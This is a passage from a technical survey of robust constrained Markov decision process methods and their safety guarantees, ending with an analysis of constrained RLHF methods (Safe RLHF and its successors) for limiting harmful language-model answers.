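The new method took between a quarter and half as long as the epigraph method at γ = 0.9. Higher values of γ are harder to compare, because the table gives only one time per environment for the new method. The epigraph method ran ten searches of 100 steps each, so much of the difference probably comes from avoiding the repeated searches. Ganguly and colleagues present their 1/ε² rate as an improvement on the epigraph method's 1/ε⁴, but the erratum has since withdrawn the proof of that rate.

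### Letting an adversary search for the kernel

The methods described so far recompute the worst-case kernel from scratch in each round. *Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Bossens and Nitanda, 2025) instead uses an adversary that moves the kernel gradually towards the worst case. The planner adjusts the policy to raise the return minus the costs weighted by their multipliers, and the adversary adjusts the kernel to lower the same quantity. The multipliers rise or fall with the costs under the current kernel. Mirror descent updates both the policy and the kernel, penalising large changes from one step to the next.

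The main theorem for learning from samples covers convex rectangular sets close to the nominal model. After about 1/ε³ samples, the loss of return and the amount by which each cost exceeds its limit, both averaged over the rounds, are at most proportional to ε. These averages use the adversary's current kernels, so a policy can appear feasible under those kernels and still break its limit under another kernel in the set.

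The earlier one-step system, which earns 10 and costs 1 with a probability q between 0.2 and 0.6, shows how. Suppose the expected cost must not exceed 0.4, and the safe option earns 1.6. When the penalty per unit of cost is below 10, the adversary lowers the combined score most by choosing q = 0.2. The measured cost is then 0.2, which is under the limit, so the penalty falls to zero and the planner keeps choosing the risky system because it earns 2. But the risky system's worst-case cost is 0.6, which exceeds the limit. The theorem's averages look fine despite this violation, which explains how the method can have a polynomial guarantee without solving the NP-hard problem.

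The theorem also assumes that the adversary's updates use exact values and that the uncertainty set is very small. For two actions, one limit and γ = 0.9, the set's stated radius is on the order of 0.0001, although the theorem does not specify the constant.

Bossens and Nitanda also claim that the error shrinks faster when all values are known exactly, as 1/T, or exponentially if the objective includes a bonus for randomising. Their argument for these rates is questionable. They take the policy after k rounds and note that ordinary gradient descent, with the final kernel and multipliers held fixed, would have reached the same policy after k steps from some other starting point. They then apply the known convergence rate for gradient descent. But any policy, however bad, can be reached in k steps from some starting point. The bound can therefore hold only if its constant depends on that point,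 and they don't seem to show that the constant stays bounded as k grows.

The paper also states that the Slater condition gives a zero duality gap, but the example of leaving home contradicts this for stationary policies. In the paper's experiments, a practical version of the method scored significantly better than its baselines on return minus a penalty for violations. These experiments used deep learning and continuous control, which the theorems for finite models don't cover.

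### Keeping track of the remaining budget

Memory can improve the guarantee in a robust constrained problem, so an algorithm may do better if it isn't restricted to stationary policies. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust Constrained MDP* (Ganguly and Ghosh, 2025) considers episodes of H steps with a single limit and adds the remaining budget to the state. If the limit is 5 and the cost so far is 3, the policy can base its next action on the remaining 2.

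If policies can use memory, we also have to specify how much of the history nature can react to. In the earlier example, where a coin toss decides whether a policy earns its reward on the left or on the right, the guaranteed reward was 5 if nature had to choose before the toss, but only 3 if it could choose separately for each outcome. Ganguly and Ghosh allow nature to react to the full history, so their guarantees also hold for a fixed kernel.

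The algorithm works backwards from the last step.

1. Draw new samples for every state and action, and build an uncertainty set around the estimated probabilities.
2. For every state and remaining budget, compute each action's worst-case future reward and worst-case total cost.
3. Choose the action probabilities with the highest worst-case reward whose expected worst-case total cost exceeds the limit by no more than ε/2.

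The third step is a linear program with one constraint, so randomising between two actions is always enough. The planner rounds the budget to a grid, which has about 6,600 values when H = 10 and ε = 0.1. It then solves one small problem for each combination of budget value, state and step. This increases the computation but hardly affects the number of samples, since the budget isn't random once the costs are known.

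For total variation sets, the algorithm needs about

SAH⁵ / ε²

samples, leaving out constants and logarithms. The resulting policy exceeds the limit by at most ε in expectation. Sets based on relative entropy add a factor of 1/(ρ²ζ²), where ρ is the set's radius and ζ is the smallest positive nominal probability. A single transition with probability 0.001 therefore multiplies the bound by at least a million for any radius up to 1.

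The guarantee on the return compares the policy with the best one that meets the limit on every path nature can produce, which is a weaker standard than the true optimum. It assumes that such a policy exists, and this is a demanding condition in the machine example. Over ten steps from Working, the nominal model gives an average of 0.83 repairs when running slow and 2.13 when running fast, so an average limit of 1.5 would be a sensible constraint. But the machine can break down at every working step at either speed, so some path has five repairs under any policy. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to limits below five, and every policy meets a limit of five or more.

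The assumption suits problems in which the planner can always stop incurring cost, such as a robot that can switch off to save its battery. It is hardest to satisfy for total variation sets, because the worst-case transitions can then lead to states that the nominal model would never reach. The algorithm only enforces the limit on expected cost, so it can achieve a higher reward than its benchmark. In one of Ganguly and Ghosh's examples, it achieves a reward of ½, while the best policy that is safe on every path achieves 0.

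The result is consistent with NP-hardness because it handles only one constraint, allows policies with memory, and guarantees only that the algorithm matches this benchmark. Ganguly and Ghosh leave open whether 1/ε² samples are enough to match the true optimum.

### Learning online against an opponent

The previous algorithm learns from a simulator before it acts. Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh (2026), in *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees*, study a learner that acts in the real process while an opponent also affects what happens. Their example is a car merging into a busy lane, where other drivers may speed up or block it. The next state is

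s′ = f(s, a, b) + noise,

where b is the opponent's action and the learner doesn't know f.

They contrast this with uncertainty sets, which they regard as unable to capture an opponent that reacts. The two approaches are closer than this suggests, because an opponent who chooses an action in each state effectively chooses that state's transition probabilities, which gives an s-rectangular set. The reward in their model may also depend on the opponent's action, but the main novelty is that the learner has to discover f during use.

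The method replaces the Lagrange multiplier with a large fixed penalty for every unit of violation and gives no credit for staying below the limit. This avoids the problem in the one-step system above. With a limit of 0.4 and a penalty above 20, the opponent does more harm by choosing q = 0.6, which breaks the limit, than by choosing q = 0.2, so the worst case used for planning includes the violation.

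After each episode, the learner updates its estimate of f and the margin of error around it. It then chooses its own policy using the most favourable dynamics within that margin, which encourages it to explore, and chooses the opponent's policy using the least favourable dynamics. The method assumes that f and the policies change smoothly with the state, and that the margins contain the true f with high probability.

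Under these conditions, the average loss of return and the average violation per episode both go to zero. An episode below the limit can't cancel one above it. But the violation is measured against the opponent's policy in that episode, not the policy that would cause the largest violation. The bound on the loss also contains a factor of Cᴴ, where C is at least 1 + L and L measures how quickly f can change. With L = 1 and H = 20 steps, this factor is at least a million.

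In each episode, the learner must also find the best policy against the worst opponent under the penalised objective. The theorem assumes it can do this exactly, so the guarantee limits how much experience the learner needs but leaves the computational difficulty unresolved. The paper acknowledges that these problems are hard to solve directly and uses an approximate method in its experiments. In those experiments, the learner stayed feasible almost throughout, while an earlier method designed for the same setting but without constraints did not.

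### The methods side by side

| Method | Main assumptions | Guarantee | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| methods of 2020 | worst-case values can be computed | none | heuristic |
| robust primal-dual | smooth gradients; some policy has room to spare | a point where updates nearly stop, after 1/ε⁴ rounds | the policy may be far from optimal |
| rectified policy optimisation | every policy visits every state often enough | error of 1/√T plus a term proportional to the set's width | corrected after review; ignoring uncertainty gives a similar bound |
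| robust natural policy gradient | one policy is best from every state; probabilities stay close to nominal | ε-optimal after 1/ε⁴ rounds, or 1/ε² with no violation if the optimum has a margin | assumptions usually fail; one proof step appears to need more |
| mirror descent with an adversary | convex rectangular set, very close to nominal | average errors proportional to ε after 1/ε³ samples, under the adversary's kernels | limits may fail under other kernels; faster rates are in doubt |
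| value iteration with a budget | one limit, which some policy meets on every path | violation at most ε; return within ε of the best policy safe on every path | competing with the true optimum is open |
| online learning against an opponent | smooth dynamics; reliable error margins; exact solution of a hard problem each episode | average loss and violation go to zero | no efficient exact method for the inner problem |

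## What safety do these guarantees give, and what do they leave out?

The policy returned by one of these algorithms can cause harm that the designer meant to rule out, even if the algorithm works perfectly and all its assumptions hold. This is because both formulations judge a policy by expected totals within a fixed model.

### What a limit on the average permits

A limit of 1 on expected cost allows a policy that costs 1 in every run, but also one that costs 100 in one run out of 100 and nothing in the rest. If costs are never negative, the limit does restrict how often disasters happen. At most one run in 100 can cost 100 or more, because any more would push the average above 1. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, prove that an average limit guarantees almost nothing beyond this. For any limit μ, any threshold τ above it and any probability below μ/τ, some cost distribution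 meets the limit and exceeds τ with that probability. A limit of 1 therefore allows a cost above 10 in 9.9 per cent of runs. If costs can be negative, even this protection disappears, because very good runs can offset very bad ones.

Discounting also reduces the weight given to late harm. With γ = 0.9, damage of 100 at step 50 counts as 100 × 0.9⁵⁰ = 0.52, so a policy that is certain to cause it can still meet a limit of 1. With γ = 0.99, the same damage counts as 60.5. The value 0.52 is correct if the process has a 1 − γ = 0.1 chance of stopping after each step, because only about one run in 200 then reaches step 50. If γ only reflects a preference for early rewards, the planner would do better to limit the undiscounted cost over a fixed number of steps, or the long-run average cost.

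Robust planning still guarantees only an expected return, so it doesn't protect against bad luck either. If the set contains only the true kernel, the robust policy is the ordinary optimal policy, and a single run can go just as badly.

### Errors that the uncertainty set misses

The kernels in an uncertainty set assign different probabilities to transitions between the same states. If the machine can catch fire but the model has only the states Working and Repair, no kernel includes a fire, however large the set is.

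The set also leaves out errors in the rewards and costs. If each repair costs 3 instead of 1, a policy that was meant to spend 1.5 spends 4.5. A planner who knows an upper bound for each cost can guard against this error fairly easily, because using those bounds in the cost table gives the worst case for every policy at once.

Faulty observations need a different calculation. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TCRL*, consider an attacker who corrupts what a controller sees, within a fixed distance of the true state. The kernel is known, but the controller may act as if it were somewhere else. Their worst-case cost satisfies

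Q(s, a) = c(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max over a′ in Ω(s′) of Q(s′, a′),

where Ω(s′) contains every action the policy would take for some permitted observation of s′. The maximum is over the controller's possible mistakes, whereas the worst-case Bellman operator takes its worst case over next-state probabilities. A planner who is unsure of both has to allow for both. In four simulated control tasks, the method cut the cost under attack by a factor of up to 191 compared with earlier methods. (The training formula in the paper has a minimum where this one has a maximum, which is probably a misprint, since it would estimate the best case.)

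### Limiting the bad runs

Stricter requirements depend on how costs vary between runs. The table applies five of them to the two policies above, assuming that each run's whole cost occurs in a single step.

| Requirement | Costs 1 in every run | Costs 100 in one run in 100 | What the state must also record |
|---|---|---|---|
| expected cost at most 1 | met | met | nothing |
| cost above 10 in at most 2% of runs | met | met | cost so far |
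| worst 5% of runs cost at most 10 on average | met | broken | cost so far |
| expected peak cost at most 1 | met | met | highest cost so far |
| cost never above 10 | met | broken | cost so far |

The last column matters because an occupation measure counts visits to states but doesn't record which visits belong to the same run. Adding the cost so far to the state fixes this. The planner can then write many of these requirements as ordinary expected costs and solve a linear program, but the number of states grows with the number of possible cost totals.

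For example, over ten steps from Working, three or more repairs happen in 35 per cent of runs if the machine runs fast and in 2.6 per cent if it runs slow. To limit this probability, the planner adds the number of repairs so far to the state and assigns a cost of 1 when the third repair begins. If an operator who can see the count runs fast until the first repair and slow afterwards, three or more repairs happen in 6.3 per cent of runs, and the expected undiscounted reward is 75.2. An operator who ignores the count and chooses between fast and slow with the same probabilities at every working step expects a reward of 74.6 at the same risk.

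Majumdar, Singh and Soudjani (2026), in *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, limit the probability of reaching an unsafe state within T steps. They state that an additive cost can't express this requirement. That is true of the original states, but an additive cost works if the state includes one extra bit recording whether the process has already been unsafe. The planner can then assign a cost of 1 to the first unsafe visit and 0 afterwards, so the expected total cost equals the probability of reaching an unsafe state.

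Their own method is for continuous systems with unknown dynamics, where nobody can list the states. It learns a barrier function B, which is never negative, starts at η or less, is at least ν in every unsafe state, and rises by at most c per step in expectation. The probability of reaching an unsafe state is then at most

(η + cT) / ν.

With η = 1, ν = 100, c = 0.01 and T = 200, the bound is 3 per cent. It weakens as T grows and depends on having learned the expected change in B accurately.

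A probability limit does not account for how bad the bad runs are, so the second policy in the table would still meet the limit if its rare disaster had a cost of a million. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) does account for this, because it is the average cost over the worst runs. In the worst 5 per cent of that policy's runs, one run in five has a cost of 100, so the CVaR is 20. CVaR is also the expected cost under the most harmful reweighting of the runs that makes no run more than 20 times as likely. A limit on CVaR therefore protects against some errors in the model as well as bad luck.

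To plan under such a limit, we can write the CVaR of a total cost C as

min over η of [ η + E max(C − η, 0) / 0.05 ].

If the state includes the cost so far, the expectation for a fixed η is an ordinary expected cost. The planner solves a linear program for each of many values of η and keeps the best policy. Haskell and Jain (2018), in *Stochastic dominance-constrained Markov decision processes*, mention an earlier argument that convex methods don't apply to the CVaR of a total cost, but that argument doesn't rule out this approach, which uses a larger state.

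Haskell and Jain avoid the larger state by limiting the distribution of costs at individual steps. For every threshold, the average amount by which step costs exceed it must be no larger than it is under a chosen benchmark. Each of these conditions is linear in the occupation measure. But they don't distinguish ten repairs in one month from one repair in each of ten months. For the machine, they add nothing to an average limit, because each step's repair cost is either 0 or 1, so the average already determines the distribution.

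### Limiting the largest cost

When a single large violation would be catastrophic, the highest cost in a run may matter more than the total. *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Mukhopadhyay, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) shows that Lagrange multipliers can fail under a limit on the expected peak cost, even when the transition kernel is known. In its example, one action gives a reward of 4, has no cost and ends the process. The other gives a reward of 8, has a cost of 0.5 and can be repeated forever. The discount factor is 0.9, and the expected peak cost must not exceed 0.4.

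The best stationary policy ends the process with probability 0.2 at each step and has a return of 25.7. The best bound from a Lagrange multiplier is 64.8. This gap is far larger than the 2 per cent in the earlier example of leaving home, but it closes if the state includes the highest cost so far. The planner then ends the process with probability 0.2 at the first step. Otherwise it takes the costly action, and the highest cost so far is then 0.5. Repeating the action can't raise that value, so the planner repeats it forever. The return is 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 80 = 64.8.

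Under both policies, the peak is 0.5 in four runs out of five, above the limit of 0.4. The average peak meets the limit only because the peak is zero in the other runs. A planner who had to keep the peak below 0.4 in every run would have to end the process immediately, for a return of 4.

The method in the paper can also underestimate the expected peak cost, because it takes the larger of the current cost and the expected later peak. Suppose the cost now is 0.5 and the later peak will be 0 or 1 with equal probability. The true expected peak is 0.75, but the method gives 0.5, so a policy that breaks a limit of 0.6 would appear to satisfy it. The estimate equals the true expected peak when the process is deterministic.

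The robust version takes the worst case over the uncertainty set separately for the reward and the peak cost. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues adapt the combined function of Ganguly and colleagues from the previous section, and leave a proof of convergence for future work. They tested the method on a simulated cart that balances a pole and should stay within 1 unit of the centre. Beyond that, the cost is the cart's distance from the centre, and letting an attempt end early has a cost of 10. Gravity varied randomly, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in training and 2.0 in the test. In the test, the robust method had a peak cost of zero, while a primal-dual method exceeded the limit of 2. That limit would have allowed the cart to go twice as far from the centre as intended.

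### Requirements that must hold in every run

In the paper's other test, a simulated running robot had to keep its joint torques low while gravity varied. The cost was the amount by which the largest torque exceeded 0.5, and the limit on the peak cost was 0.1. The robust method stayed within the limit and had the highest return in the test. But the controller sets the torques directly, so a designer could also have enforced this limit under any gravity by capping the torques at 0.6.

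A more general procedure applies when danger lies in the states that an action leads to.

1. Start with all the states that are safe in themselves.
2. Remove every state in which each action has some chance of leading outside the remaining set.
3. Repeat until no more states drop out, then forbid any action that could leave the set.

The planner can solve an ordinary or robust MDP with the remaining actions. The procedure depends only on which transitions are possible, so it is fast and doesn't need accurate probabilities. With a rectangular uncertainty set, a transition counts as possible if at least one kernel in the set gives it positive probability.

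The drawback is that there may be no policy left to choose. The machine can break down at either speed, so no policy can rule out a breakdown. Majumdar and colleagues allow a small probability of failure partly to handle systems like this.

### Language models under a limit on harm

Researchers also use constrained MDPs to train language models to be helpful while limiting harm. The state is the prompt and the answer so far, and each action adds a token (a word or part of one) to that text, so the transition kernel for a single answer is known exactly. The starting distribution, meaning which prompts people will send, is uncertain, and so is how to score the answers.

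Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) introduced this approach in *Safe RLHF*. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model against a learned score of human preferences. They asked crowdworkers to rank answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness and to label each answer safe or unsafe. From these judgements they trained a reward model and a cost model, which assigns positive costs to harmful answers and negative costs to harmless ones.

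"Safe RLHF" starts from the requirement that every answer to every prompt have a cost of at most zero. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee this, so the paper instead limits the average cost and enforces the limit with a Lagrange multiplier. After three rounds of training on a 7-billion-parameter model, the share of answers that crowdworkers labelled harmful fell from 53.08 to 2.45 per cent.

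Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, point out that safe answers can offset unsafe ones in this average. A model that scores −10 on one prompt and 5 on another averages −2.5, which is within the limit of zero. In their tests, the Safe RLHF model had an average cost of −12.50, but the same cost model rated 9.4 per cent of its answers unsafe.

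Their alternative penalises only the positive part of each cost, so a safe answer earns no credit. It raised the share of answers that the cost model scored as safe from 90.6 to 96.1 per cent. On a largely different set of prompts, GPT-4 rated 72 per cent of the new method's answers safe, compared with 51 per cent of the Safe RLHF model's.

Even this penalty can't make every answer harmless. Training normally also includes a relative-entropy penalty for moving away from the starting model. For a fixed price λ, the best policy multiplies the starting model's probability of each answer by a factor proportional to

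exp( (reward − λ × cost) / b ),

where b is the strength of that penalty. The factor is never zero. If a harmful and a harmless answer start out equally likely and equally helpful, with costs of 5 and 0, then at λ = b = 1 the harmful one keeps a probability of 0.7 per cent. A higher price lowers this further but never removes it.

The formula also means that each penalty weight has exactly one best policy, unlike in the machine example. In theory, the right fixed weight would therefore do as well as an adaptive one. Dai and colleagues tried seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100, and all of them did worse than Safe RLHF, probably because training was imperfect or the weights they tried were too far apart.

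### What the successors limit instead

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) adds a test on prompts held back from training. The method returns the model only if an upper confidence bound on its average cost is within the limit, and otherwise reports that it found no solution. With 1,000 test prompts, a standard deviation of 10 and 95 per cent confidence, the measured average would have to be about 0.5 below the limit. The test protects against a lucky estimate, but it only checks the average. If one prompt in 10,000 leads to a disastrous answer, there is a 90 per cent chance that the 1,000 test prompts include no such prompt.

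*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares the trained model's whole distribution of costs with the starting model's. The method sorts both sets of costs from lowest to highest and requires the improvements at each rank to add up to a set amount. Counting only the improvements at the highest costs gives a version based on CVaR. The cost model rated 97 per cent of this version's answers safe, compared with 93 per cent for Safe RLHF, but the answers were less helpful. On unfamiliar prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, another language model preferred the new method's answer in 28.6 per cent of comparisons and Safe RLHF's in 24.9 per cent. Both figures varied by several percentage points between training runs, so this is weak evidence of an improvement.

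The requirement counts improvements but ignores ranks where the new model is worse. Suppose half the starting model's answers cost 0 and half cost 10, while half the new model's answers cost −30 and half cost 15. The new model improves by 30 in the lower half. Averaged over all ranks, that counts as an improvement of 15, more than the 10 the paper requires, even though the new model's worst answers are worse. The theorem on CVaR requires such deteriorations to vanish, and the paper only observes that they usually do in practice. The CVaR version is less exposed to this problem because it ignores improvements among answers that were already safe.

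Entesari and Fazlyab fine-tune a safety-trained model for a new task. They want the loss on a safe answer to rise by more than 0.1 for at most 5 per cent of safety examples. Training can't use this share directly because it jumps whenever an example crosses the threshold, so they use a smoother upper bound. With their settings, this bound requires the average rise in loss to be at most 0.005, counting any decrease as zero. The 5 per cent limit then follows from the same argument that bounds how often a non-negative cost can be large. It holds exactly only if training uses the full safety dataset and very small steps, but in practice each step uses a small random sample.

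In the hardest tests, half of the fine-tuning examples were harmful. The table gives results for a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, with a classifier judging which answers were harmful.

| Model | Harmful answers, sentiment task | Accuracy | Harmful answers, maths task | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| before fine-tuning | 35.0% | 94.0% | 35.0% | 17.0% |
| ordinary fine-tuning | 54.6% | 97.3% | 63.7% | 63.3% |
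| with the safety limit | 34.0% | 95.7% | 36.0% | 26.7% |

The limit reduced performance only slightly on the sentiment task but prevented most of the improvement in maths. It is also relative to the starting model, so a Llama model that gave harmful answers to 78.6 per cent of the test prompts before fine-tuning still did so for 77.6 per cent after the sentiment task.

### What happens to the theorems

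In all of these methods, the limit applies to a measured or learned score, which may not match actual harm. The cost model that Dai and colleagues trained on all three rounds of data classified 85.8 per cent of test answers correctly as safe or unsafe, and ranked 70.4 per cent of pairs correctly. They released the model, and *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it as the measure of harm. If the learned cost is too low by e on average for the final model's answers, the true average cost can exceed the limit by e. Test accuracy doesn't bound this error, because training pushes the final model towards answers with low learned costs, including harmful ones that the cost model wrongly scores as safe.

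The optimisation is also approximate. Strong duality holds when the planner can choose any randomised policy, but a neural network can represent only some of them. *ConstrainedSQL* (2025) shows that the duality gap depends on how closely the network can approximate the others. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) bounds the average loss of reward over T training rounds. One term in the bound shrinks as 1/T^(1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds. Other terms come from limited data and don't shrink with T. Like the earlier guarantees for averages over rounds, this bound doesn't cover the last model.

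A change in users can break a cost limit even when the cost model is perfect and the optimisation is exact. Suppose a language model has a cost of −10 on ordinary prompts and 5 on hostile ones. Its average cost meets a limit of zero as long as hostile prompts make up no more than two thirds of the total. A developer who measured the average on ordinary users could find the limit broken once the model became popular with hostile ones, even though the model hadn't changed. This is the same dependence on the starting distribution that Tercan and Ozay measured with the pendulum. A separate limit for each type of prompt would remove this dependence, provided the developer can list the types.

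Dai and colleagues trained only on single answers. In a longer conversation, the user's replies become part of the transition kernel, so their probabilities are uncertain too. A robust constrained MDP could in principle cover this with an uncertainty set of possible replies, but the guarantee would apply only to users whose behaviour the set includes.
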